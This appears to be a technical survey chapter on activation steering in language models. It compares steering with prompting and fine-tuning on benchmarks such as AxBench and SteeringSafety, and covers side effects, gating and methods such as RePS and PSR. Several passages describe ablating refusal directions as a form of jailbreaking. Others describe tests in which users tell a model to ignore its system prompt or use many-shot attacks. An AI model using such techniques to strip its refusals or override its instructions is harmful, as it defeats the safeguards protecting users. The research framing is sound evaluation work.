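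### Side effects on other safety behaviours

Steering can also change behaviours that have little to do with general ability. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as SteeringControl in 2025, steered three models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less social bias, then measured the effects on other behaviours across 18 datasets. Making a model refuse less amounts to jailbreaking it, which is the main use of refusal vectors.

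They compared CAA with four other methods. Two of these remove a direction instead of adding one. The simpler version takes the unit vector $\hat v$ for refusal and subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along it:

$$x \rightarrow x - (x\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

These two methods were the most effective against refusal and usually closed more than half the gap between the unsteered model and complete compliance. No method closed more than 20% of the gap on bias, where the models already scored well. Results on hallucination varied by model.

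To measure side effects, Siu and colleagues took the change in score on each of the $n$ datasets outside the target behaviour and calculated the root mean square:

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

Squaring makes an improvement count the same as an equal decline, so $E$ measures all unintended change, not only harm. Social behaviours such as sycophancy and brand bias changed most, and the worst decline was 76%. Making a model refuse less sometimes made its moral judgements less accurate, by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved some models' political answers to the left by up to 28% and others' to the right by up to 25%. A developer could hardly have predicted these shifts from the contrastive pairs, which were unrelated to politics.

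Reasoning, by contrast, changed by less than 2% on average, which seems to conflict with Raj's ten-point fall on GSM8K. Two differences between the studies could explain this. The main reasoning tests in *SteeringSafety* are multiple choice, so the model does not have to produce a long correct solution. Siu and colleagues also discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. When they dropped this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but the side effects often more than doubled.

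### The same vector on different inputs

Most of these figures are averages, which can hide cases like those Tan and colleagues found in 2024, where steering had the opposite of its intended effect on individual inputs. For example, if a vector raises the probability of the wanted answer by 0.30 on 60% of questions and lowers it by 0.15 on the rest, the average gain is 0.12, about what Raj measured.

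Later results support the general point that a vector's effect depends on the input. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language-technology research and tested them on political questions, and did the reverse. In 14 of 16 cases the average effect was still in the intended direction, but it was clearly different from zero in only 9. In one case, steering Mistral against sycophancy made it slightly more sycophantic about politics. Among the vectors that clearly worked on their own topic, the median vector kept 46.5% of its effect on the other topic.

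These results are also averages, so they cannot show on how many individual questions the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. They do suggest that a change of topic is more likely to weaken a vector's effect than to reverse it.

Changing the language mostly increased the damage from steering. Yang and colleagues built vectors from English examples and tested them on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the 2B model, the difference-in-means vector expressed the concept about as strongly as in English, but relevance and fluency each fell by more than twice as much. Overall, the vector kept 46% of its benefit, while the prompt kept all of it. The gap was much smaller in the 9B model, where the vector kept 88% and the prompt 95%.

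The choice of training examples also matters, at least when there are few of them. Yang and colleagues built each vector five times from different sets of 24 examples. In the 2B model, the difference-in-means vector raised the combined score by an average of only 0.03 out of 2, less than the typical variation between sets (0.04). Raj also cites Braun and colleagues (2025), who link a vector's reliability to how well the activations of positive and negative examples separate. This suggests a quick check for overlap before steering, because if the two groups overlap heavily, the difference between their averages is probably a poor summary of the behaviour.

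### Why a push causes damage

One proposed explanation is that strong steering produces activations that no real text would produce. Later layers were trained only on activations from real text, so they have not learned to process these.

Measurements of real activations make this plausible. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of the activation vector at a given layer hardly varies between prompts, with a standard deviation between 2.5% and 7.3% of the mean in the four models studied. Adding a steering vector usually changes this length. If the steering vector is at right angles to the activation and $\eta$ times as long, the new length is $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ times the old one. A steering vector a fifth as long as the activation therefore adds only 2%, which is less than one standard deviation in all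 four models. One half as long as the activation adds 12%, which is more than one standard deviation in all of them.

But length can't be the whole explanation. Spherical Steering, one of the methods Yang and colleagues tested, rotates the activation without changing its length. In the 2B model, it lowered fluency by 0.23 out of 2 while raising the concept score by only 0.08. An activation of normal length can still point in a direction that text rarely or never produces.

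Raj found that perplexity rose with the size of the push relative to the activation, with a rank correlation of 0.82. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because a larger push would also do more damage if the vector contained unwanted components. Raj's random vectors could have helped separate these possibilities, but Raj reports only their effect on the target behaviour, not on the protected tests.

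Unwanted components probably explain some side effects, especially at low strengths. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering towards some concepts slightly improved MMLU scores, while steering the opposite way removed the gain or turned it into a loss. If the damage came only from leaving the range of normal activations, both directions should have lowered the score. Siu and colleagues suggest that models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap and moving along one also moves others, but they say their data cannot test this hypothesis.

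### Steering fewer numbers

If a steering vector contains unwanted components, one remedy is to change only the entries that matter. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, start from the fact that multiplying a weight matrix by an activation gives a weighted sum of the matrix's columns:

$$Wx = \sum_i x_i\, W_{:,i}$$

Each entry $x_i$ controls how much column $i$ contributes to the result, and different columns favour different output tokens. Steering a whole vector amplifies helpful and harmful columns together.

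Their method, AUSteer, counts how often each entry is higher for the positive example in a contrastive pair than for the negative one. It keeps at most 100 of the most consistent entries across the model and rescales them:

$$x_i \rightarrow (1+\gamma_i)\,x_i$$

If an entry is higher in 90% of pairs, $\gamma_i$ is 0.9 times the steering strength, or −0.9 times if the entry is lower in 90% of pairs.

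Feng and colleagues compared steering a whole attention head of Llama 2 with changing a single entry in it, using BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The unsteered model scored 70.52%, the better of two whole-head methods scored 73.70%, and changing one entry gave 74.53%. They tried about 32 entries, so part of this lead may come from picking the best one. Their full comparison, on five tests of common sense and arithmetic, is stronger evidence. The version of AUSteer that works on feed-forward blocks averaged 61.3% on Llama 2, 84.0% on Gemma 2 9B and 81.5% on Qwen3 8B. CAA, which changes thousands of entries, averaged 58.5%, 81.1% and 80.6%. Choosing the entries at random gave only 79.1% on Gemma 2, so it matters which entries are changed.

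But these scores come from the tasks that the steering aimed to improve, so they do not show that changing fewer entries does less harm elsewhere. Yang and colleagues did measure side effects, and AUSteer caused very few. But at the strengths they selected, it also had almost no effect on the target, lowering the average concept score by about 0.01 on both Gemma models.

They used only ten entries, which may have been too few. The rescaling could also be the cause, since multiplying an entry close to zero leaves it close to zero. AUSteer may therefore be able to strengthen a distinction the model is already making, such as yes versus no, but not to introduce a topic absent from the prompt.

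### Steering only some prompts

Another remedy is to steer only when a prompt calls for it. Siu and colleagues tested a gate that compares the prompt's activations with a reference vector and applies steering only if they are similar enough. For refusal, the gate kept the full effect of unfiltered steering and reduced side effects to about the level of the filtered version. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective setting and added few side effects.

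The gate did not work well for bias. Prompts about bias looked so much like ordinary instructions that the gate often turned steering on when it should have stayed off. A gate also does not remove side effects on the prompts where it turns steering on. Llama 3.1 still became easier to jailbreak and more biased when it was steered against one kind of hallucination.

Dalili and colleagues use a more elaborate gate in their method, COBRAS. It measures how close a prompt's activation is to the examples of wanted behaviour and to the examples of unwanted behaviour, and multiplies the two results. The product is high only if the prompt resembles both sets, which means the examples cover that kind of prompt. COBRAS then compares this score with those of familiar prompts it has set aside, and weakens or switches off steering if the new prompt ranks too low. A truthfulness vector can then act on a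 question about a common misconception without affecting an arithmetic problem.

COBRAS also adjusts the strength to the activation. With $\mu$ as the unit vector from the average unwanted example towards the average wanted one, it multiplies the push by

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{2\kappa\cos(x,\mu)}}$$

where $\kappa$ sets how sharply the strength changes. If $\kappa$ is 5, an activation with a cosine of −0.3 gets 95% of the push, and one with a cosine of 0.3 gets 5%. This addresses the complaint that CAA pushes just as hard when the behaviour is already present.

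Dalili and colleagues report that several earlier methods improved truthfulness but greatly lowered scores on MMLU and GSM8K. Across four models, COBRAS beat earlier methods in nearly all tests of helpfulness, truthfulness and toxicity, while largely preserving performance on unrelated tasks. The researchers also offer a simpler form of the gate that developers can add to other steering methods.

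Gating suits behaviours tied to a recognisable kind of prompt, such as refusing harmful requests. It helps less when a developer wants a behaviour everywhere. If every answer should be formal, the formality vector has to stay on for algebra problems too, and any damage it does to the model's algebra remains.

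## AxBench: prompting, fine-tuning and steering compared on 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a large benchmark that compares steering directly with prompting and fine-tuning. In its tests, prompts written by a language model scored highest and fine-tuning came second. Difference in means and sparse autoencoders, the two best-known sources of steering vectors, scored far lower.

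### The data and the score

AxBench's concepts are 500 of the short labels that language models had already written for features of Gemma 2, such as "terms related to apple trees". The features come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that split a model's activations into many features. The task is to answer an ordinary instruction, such as "explain how to sort a list of numbers", while working the concept into the answer.

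*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, describes the data and the test procedure. Each concept has 144 training examples, of which 72 have responses containing the concept and 72 have ordinary responses to different instructions. The models are the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Each model has a list of 500 concepts for each of two layers.

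AxBench tests each method on ten new instructions per concept, at several steering strengths. Five of the instructions are used to choose the strength, and the other five to compute the score. Prompting has no strength to choose, so steering gets a little tuning that prompting does not.

GPT-4o-mini rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for concept, instruction following and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which Yang and colleagues later adopted. It is 0 if any rating is 0, and otherwise 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Because the lowest nonzero score is 1, an average of 0.2 means that at least 80% of the responses were rated 0 on at least one criterion.

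### The trained methods

GPT-4o-mini writes the prompt, which is an instruction to include the concept in every response. This text goes before the user's instruction.

Full fine-tuning and LoRA change the model's weights so that it predicts the responses containing the concept. LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning) trains on the same responses but leaves the weights alone. It edits the activations of the prompt's tokens at four layers:

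$$x \rightarrow x + (xW_1 + b - xW_2)\,W_2^{\top}$$

The columns of $W_2$ are $r$ orthogonal directions, so $xW_2$ gives the activation's coordinates along them. The formula replaces those coordinates with the learned $xW_1 + b$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Papers that use AxBench list LoReFT under fine-tuning, presumably because it needs a training run, but its mechanism is a form of activation steering.

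ReFT-r1, which Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, learns a single direction. Gradient descent adjusts this direction until the steered model assigns a high probability to the training responses, which means minimising

$$-\sum_i \log p_{\text{steered}}(y_i \mid \text{instruction},\, y_{<i})$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of a response that contains the concept. Difference in means has no such feedback, because nothing in the procedure checks what the resulting vector does to the output.

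### Sparse autoencoders and Golden Gate Claude

An SAE rebuilds each activation as a sum of feature directions:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_f z_f\, w_f + b$$

$w_f$ is the direction of feature $f$ and $z_f$ is how active the feature is. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the number of active features, so most $z_f$ are zero for any given token. People or language models then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

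One common way to steer with a feature is to set $z_f$ to a chosen value $\alpha$ and keep everything else, including the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The other terms cancel, which leaves

$$x \rightarrow x + (\alpha - z_f)\, w_f$$

This is ordinary activation steering, except that it adds less of the direction when the feature is already active. Unlike CAA, it takes the direction from an SAE, which supplies thousands of directions at once without any examples of a target behaviour. Somebody then has to find the right one.

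The best-known demonstration of activation steering came in May 2024. Anthropic had found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and it amplified this feature and let the public talk to the modified model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic contrasted the method with system prompts and fine-tuning, and called it "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations.

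Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) covers 29 features of the same model, most of them about social bias or politics. Steering strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to MMLU accuracy, while strengths outside that range reduced it sharply. Within that range, steering changed the model's answers, but often not the ones the features' labels suggested. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views shifted answers about immigration by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration.

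Two features, for neutrality and for multiple perspectives, tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories tested. In a small comparison on abortion and immigration, Anthropic also found that prompting and feature steering had comparable intended and unintended effects. AxBench made the same comparison on a much larger scale.

### A clear win for the prompt on the larger model

The averages in the last column cover both layers of both models, except for full fine-tuning, which Wu, Arora and colleagues ran only on the 2B model:

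| Method | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

Any response that scores above zero scores at least 1, so at most 24% of the responses steered by difference in means and 17% of those steered by SAE features can have scored above zero.

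Prompting's lead comes almost entirely from the 9B model. On the 2B model, LoReFT scored about the same as prompting, and slightly higher at layer 10 (0.701 against 0.698). On the 9B model, prompting's score was over 0.3 higher than on the 2B model and LoReFT's was about 0.05 higher, while LoRA's was slightly lower. Prompting probably gained the most because the 9B model follows instructions better.

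AxBench also tests detection, which means classifying whether a text contains a concept. A steering vector can be used to detect a concept if its dot product with the activations is high for texts with the concept and low for others. Difference in means was among the best methods for detection. ReFT-r1 did well on both detection and steering, and SAEs did poorly on both.

So a direction can be excellent for detecting a concept and still be nearly useless for making the model write about it. Similarly, Li and colleagues found in 2023 that the direction learned by their truthfulness probe steered hardly better than a random one. Detection only requires that the activations differ along the direction, while steering also requires the later layers to use that difference to produce the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes SAE features that mostly respond to the input from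 those that mostly affect the output. Many features chosen by the texts that activate them will be the wrong kind for steering, which the paper gives as a reason why earlier SAE results were weak.

### Were the losers badly prepared?

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because it relied on poor labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest. They dropped rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches from each forum. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with each of these features, choosing the strength separately for each one.

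On several forums these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA and several times the original SAE result, but they still scored lower than the prompt. Part of the gain probably comes from easier concepts, since the prompt's score also rose on the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also started from the features and kept those that matched some tag well, whereas a developer starts from a concept and needs a feature for it. Their result therefore shows that SAEs contain good steering directions for some topics, but not necessarily for the topic a developer has in mind. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "*controlled* damage" to the model and think it is mainly useful in research, for testing whether a feature's label is right.

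AxBench may also have put difference in means at a disadvantage. Its examples with and without the concept answer different instructions, so they are not contrastive pairs, and the average difference can partly reflect the instructions. But Yang and colleagues used 72 contrastive pairs per concept, and steering with their vector still produced the concept less than half as strongly as prompting did. The source of the activations may matter more, since Ye and colleagues got much better difference-in-means vectors from prompts that stop just before the model shows the behaviour, which AxBench did not try.

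Fine-tuning used only 72 responses per concept, far fewer than usual, and its scores depend on the training settings. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for a rank-8 LoRA on the 2B model, compared with AxBench's 0.641 for LoRA and 0.731 for prompting. That experiment used shorter responses and different instructions, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the gap is so large that LoRA could probably have scored higher than 0.641 on AxBench.

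The judge is another source of error. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave a concept score of 0 to several responses about exactly the right topic. But when Yang and colleagues had five people rate 30 responses each, the judge's ratings correlated with theirs (0.58) about as well as theirs did with one another (0.57). That is only moderate agreement, but such errors would have to favour prompts heavily to produce the gap between 0.894 and 0.239.

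### Concepts that are easy to ask for

The choice of concepts favours prompting in one respect, because every AxBench concept began as a short English phrase and can therefore be asked for in words. A vector might do better on a behaviour that is easy to demonstrate but hard to describe, such as one author's sense of humour, but AxBench has no such concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen add that the comparison may seem unfair because developers trained the model to follow prompts. This explains why prompting wins, but it is hardly a reason to discount the result, since a developer who wants to change a chat model's behaviour already benefits from that training.

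The concepts make steering easier in another respect, because most are shallow. A response can satisfy "terms related to apple trees" by mentioning an orchard. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested steering on behaviours at several levels of detail, in areas such as personality and language features, and found that steering got worse as the target became deeper and more specific. Harder concepts would therefore not necessarily narrow the gap.

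### RePS: training the vector on preferences

Wu, Yu and colleagues suspected that the training objective was holding steering back. ReFT-r1 learns only from responses that contain the concept, while chat models also learn from comparisons between better and worse responses. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), gives the vector such comparisons. For each instruction they have a response $y^c$ that contains the concept and an ordinary response $y$ that doesn't. With the vector added, the method tries to increase

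$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log p_{\text{steered}}(y^c) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_{\text{steered}}(y)$$

The vertical bars denote length in tokens, and dividing by length keeps long responses from being at a disadvantage. The factor $\beta$ is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model assigns a much lower probability to $y^c$ than to $y$. For example, an answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is very unlikely, so it gets a large weight. An earlier method, BiPO, instead kept the steered model close to the original and scored no higher than 0.22 on any of the Gemma 2 tests.

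For the second term, $\Delta^{-}$, the method removes the activation's component along the vector, if that component is positive, and trains the model to prefer the ordinary response instead. The full loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta^{+}) - \log\sigma(\Delta^{-})$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This trains one vector both to add a concept and to suppress it.

The table compares a vector trained with RePS with one trained only to predict the responses containing the concept:

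| Model and layer | Prompt | ReFT-r1 | Prediction only | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.633 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.509 | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.630 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.401 | 0.580 | 0.624 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | – | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | – | 1.228 | 1.269 |

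(The Gemma 3 tests used 100 concepts and allowed much longer responses, so their scores are not comparable with the others.)

RePS beat the prompt only in the first row. Some of its improvement over ReFT-r1 has little to do with the preference objective. At layer 20 of the 9B model, the prediction-only vector scored 0.158 higher than ReFT-r1, and RePS added another 0.104. Wu, Yu and colleagues had searched extensively for good training settings and made training more stable by varying the steering strength at random. On the Gemma 3 models, the preference objective added no more than 0.04.

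These results also count against the objection that AxBench's models were too small. On Gemma 3 12B and 27B, the RePS vector reached 83% and 82% of the prompt's score, the same proportion as at layer 20 of the 9B model. Both methods scored higher on larger models, but steering did not catch up. Higher-rank edits did worse. Trained with RePS, LoReFT beat the prompt on the 2B model with a score of 0.805, but on the 27B model it scored only 0.436 and LoRA 0.982. Wu, Yu and colleagues say a more thorough search for training settings might improve both.

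### Suppressing a concept when the user wants it

The RePS vector did better against a prompt when the aim was to keep something out of a response. In the ordinary version of this test, where the user's request invites the concept, a prompt forbidding it still won, by 1.258 to 1.031 on Gemma 3 27B. Wu, Yu and colleagues then made the user hostile. They took 20 rules similar to those in IFEval, which a program can check, and had the user tell the model to ignore its system prompt:

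| Model | Prompt | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.561 | 0.952 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.275 | 0.734 |

The prompt's score fell as the models got larger, probably because a model that follows instructions well also follows the instruction to disregard earlier ones. The vector is not part of the text, so the user has nothing to countermand. (For Gemma 2 9B the table shows the better of two layers. At the other, the vector scored 0.518, slightly below the prompt.)

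Another attack fills the prompt with many example conversations that break the rule. The steering vector again resisted it much better than a prompt placed before the user's message, but only about as well as a prompt placed after the message, though the later position made the model more likely to reveal the system prompt. This is one of the better arguments for steering, because it rests on a property that no prompt wording can fully copy.

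### HyperSteer: a vector from a description

CAA, ReFT-r1 and RePS all need examples and a new vector for every concept, while a prompt needs only a sentence. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) tried to make steering as convenient by training a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept. The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the steered model with some later layers removed. In the best version, it also takes the steered model's activations on the user's instruction as input, so it can produce different vectors for the same concept, such as apple trees, in a sorting tutorial and in a letter of complaint.

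Its training data covered about 16,000 AxBench concepts. On these concepts, with new instructions, it scored 0.742 on the 2B model and 1.091 on the 9B model, slightly above prompting's 0.731 and 1.075. On concepts outside the training data, it scored 0.608 and 0.934, while prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091. Much of its performance comes from access to the user's instruction, since a version given only the concept description scored 0.373 and 0.633 on unseen concepts.

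The result for unseen concepts is the fairer comparison with prompting, since a prompt needs no training on a concept. Given only a description of an unseen concept, the hypernetwork still did better on the 9B model than ReFT-r1 did after training on that concept. Sun and colleagues found that the hypernetwork's score rose by a roughly constant amount each time they multiplied the number of training concepts by the same factor, so each further gain of that size requires adding more concepts than the last.

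Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) introduced FLAS, which also works from a description, in *Beyond Steering Vector*. Instead of adding one vector to every token, a small trained network moves each token's activation in three steps and recalculates the direction at each step. On unseen concepts, FLAS scored 1.015 on the 2B model, well above prompting, and 1.113 on the 9B model, only 0.022 above prompting. It needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts to outscore prompting on the 2B model. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that a different method, which trains steering to imitate the effect of a prompt, also outscored prompting on AxBench.

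AxBench doesn't measure the extra damage that Yang and colleagues found with every activation steering method stronger than the prompt, so its scores alone are not enough to compare the methods.

### What a prompt costs to run

Zhengxuan Wu, the lead author of AxBench, is the same Wu who found that steering saves little memory compared with prompting. The figures in *On representation steering* follow from a short calculation. For every token in the context, the KV cache holds a key of $d_k$ numbers and a value of $d_v$ numbers at each of $L$ layers. A steering prompt of $n$ tokens therefore takes up

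$$n\,(d_k + d_v)\,L$$

numbers, and its share of a context of $C$ tokens is simply $n/C$. The 100 tokens in Wu's example are a realistic length, as *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) puts the average AxBench-style prompt at 93 tokens.

Wu's example model has 32 layers, keys and values of 64 numbers each, and activations of 4,096 numbers. Each token therefore takes up $128 \times 32 = 4{,}096$ numbers in the cache, the same number as a steering vector. Replacing the prompt with a vector in this model saves the memory of all but one of the prompt's tokens. Real models usually have several sets of keys and values per layer, so the vector is even smaller relative to the cache, while the prompt's share of the cache stays the same.

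The prompt also adds computation, because each new token has to attend to it. Wu estimates this overhead at well under 1% once the context reaches a few thousand tokens, even for a 400-token prompt. Steering avoids this overhead, but the developer has to store and load the vectors and fit them into the software that runs the model.

The more successful methods also lose some of steering's advantage in computation. HyperSteer has to run most of a second model to produce its vector. FLAS adds a network of 98 million parameters to the 2B model and runs it three times for every token. By a rough count of parameters, this adds about a tenth to the computation. When run only once per token, FLAS still beat the prompt on the 2B model, 0.837 to 0.762, but even that probably takes more computation per token than the prompt it replaces.

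## Activation steering trained to imitate a prompt

One of the methods that outscored prompting on AxBench learns from prompts. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), Geert Heyman and Frederik Vandeputte of Nokia Bell Labs measure how an instruction changes a model's activations, then train a small steering module to make similar changes without the instruction.

### The instruction as a difference between two runs

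Suppose a model has answered "Why is the sky blue?" with "Answer formally" in its prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte take the finished answer and run the model over it twice, once with the instruction in front and once without. The answer is the same both times, so any difference in its activations must come from the instruction. At one layer and for token $i$ of the answer, that difference is

$$\Delta_i = x_i^{\text{with}} - x_i^{\text{without}}$$

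Adding $\Delta_i$ to the activation from the run without the instruction gives exactly the activation from the run with it. Prompting is therefore a kind of activation steering with a different vector for every token, but computing those vectors requires the prompt.

Adding one constant vector, as CAA does, would have the same effect if all the differences at a layer lay along one direction and had the same length. The linear representation hypothesis gives some reason to expect a single direction. But Heyman and Vandeputte found that the lengths varied greatly from token to token in Llama 3.2 3B under instructions to be sycophantic. They saw the same in other models and with other traits.

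The instruction had its strongest effects at sentence markers and at points where the answer could become sycophantic, and it barely affected many other tokens. For example, the word after "I" might be "agree" or "doubt", but in the middle of a long word the next token is mostly predictable.

### Letting each token set its own strength

Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), keeps the single direction but lets the size of the push vary:

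$$x \;\rightarrow\; x + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(w\cdot x + b)\,v$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training learns the direction $v$, the vector $w$ and the number $b$, while $\alpha$ is the steering strength. At strength 1, steering adds $3v$ to a token's activation if $w\cdot x + b$ is 3, and leaves the activation unchanged if $w\cdot x + b$ is −1.

The push is computed from $x$ because of how attention works. The model computes a token's query from its activation, and the query determines how much the token takes from the instruction. The activation should therefore contain information about how strongly the instruction would affect the token, and $w$ can replace the missing instruction's key.

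Single-layer PSR makes this edit at one layer, so it can fully replace a prompt only if the instruction has no direct effect in later layers. All-layer PSR has a separate $w$, $b$ and $v$ for every layer, and each edit applies to activations already steered by the edits at earlier layers.

Heyman and Vandeputte tried two training objectives. The first minimises the squared difference between the steered activations and those from the prompted run, at the steered layer and all later ones. The second maximises the probability of the answer from the prompted run, much as ReFT-r1 does, without requiring the activations to match.

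For personas and formats, the training data includes only answers in which the prompt worked. The steered model can outperform the prompt it imitates because it isn't trained on the prompt's failures. The method still needs a prompt that works at least some of the time.

### Personas at equal coherence

The persona test covers three traits from earlier work on persona vectors: evil, sycophantic and hallucinating. For each trait, Heyman and Vandeputte generated 1,000 prompted answers, using five instructions and 20 questions, and filtered them for training. They tested on 20 other questions, using for each method the strength at which its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. These are the average trait scores out of 100, with all the trained methods matching activations:

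| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

All-layer PSR beat the prompt on all three models, by about a point on the two Llama models and by 12 points on Qwen, where the prompt was least effective.

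The results only partly support varying the steering by token. Doing so added 9 to 25 points when steering one layer, but when steering all layers, PSR averaged 90.9 and constant vectors 90.2. Steering every layer instead of one made a much larger difference than varying it by token. However, constant vectors were more likely than PSR to ruin the answers when the strength was too high.

### More of the concept, less of the answer

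On AxBench, all-layer PSR again came out ahead of the prompt. These are the overall scores, again with every trained method matching activations:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| PSR, one layer | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |

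The better training objective depended on the model. Training single-layer PSR to match outputs instead raised its score to 0.618 on the 2B model but lowered it to 0.667 on the 9B model.

PSR outscores the prompt because it expresses the concept more strongly, although its relevance scores are lower. On the 2B model, all-layer PSR scored 1.064 for concept and 1.427 for relevance, compared with 0.719 and 1.760 for the prompt. On the 9B model, it scored 1.202 and 1.743, compared with 1.055 and 1.858. PSR still scores higher overall because AxBench takes the harmonic mean of three ratings, which depends most on the lowest one, and the prompt's lowest rating was usually for concept.

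Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested all-layer PSR independently. On the 9B model, it expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt but also did more damage. It raised the concept score by 1.30, with average damage of 0.12 across their measures on a normalised scale. PSR is therefore one of the strongest steering methods, but these results don't show that it is better than a prompt when side effects also matter.

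### Format instructions

Prompting did better when the instructions were more exact. Heyman and Vandeputte used a version of IFEval that Stolfo and colleagues had adapted for steering, with 12 types of format instruction and requests to answer in one of 14 languages. The table gives the percentage of instructions followed, averaged over instruction types, for PSR trained to match outputs:

| Method | Phi-3 mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
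|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| PSR, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| PSR, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Prompt and one-layer PSR | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

PSR does worse partly because five of the format types in the test include a detail that varies, such as how many sections to write, and a single module for "multiple sections" can't specify whether to write two or three. Without those types, all-layer PSR beat the prompt on three of the four models, for example by 78.8% to 67.6% on Phi-3 mini. On Gemma 2 9B, which follows written instructions best, the prompt still won by 85.4% to 78.1%.

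For several other instruction types, training to match activations hardly reduced the error. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that one direction per layer is too simple to reproduce what those instructions do. Training to match outputs worked better in most cases because the steered model only has to produce the right text.

Combining the prompt with single-layer PSR raised accuracy by 7 to 24 points over the prompt alone, but lowered coherence by up to 6 points on a 100-point scale. The combination also scored 11 to 23 points higher on instructions without details such as the number of sections to write, so the presence of such details in the prompt doesn't fully explain the gain.

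### How close the imitation comes

To measure how well a method reproduces a prompt's effect inside the model, Heyman and Vandeputte divide the size of its error by the size of the change the prompt makes:

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta^{\text{prompt}} - \Delta^{\text{steering}}\rVert}{\lVert \Delta^{\text{prompt}}\rVert}$$

A perfect copy scores 0, and an unsteered model scores 1. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, from layer 10 onwards, all-layer PSR was closer to the prompt than differently worded instructions for the same trait were to one another. A constant vector added at one layer scored above 1 at that layer, so it left the activations further from the prompted ones than they were without steering. Its error fell below 1 in later layers, which suggests that those layers partly corrected the change.

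Steering that closely imitates a prompt does not necessarily show how the prompt works. PSR and constant vectors at all layers both produced activations close to the prompted ones, yet their vectors had little in common. Training adjusts all the layers together, so the vector at layer 12 may partly compensate for the steering at layer 5. A developer therefore can't learn what the instruction does at layer 12 by inspecting that vector, which weakens the argument that steering works through readable components.

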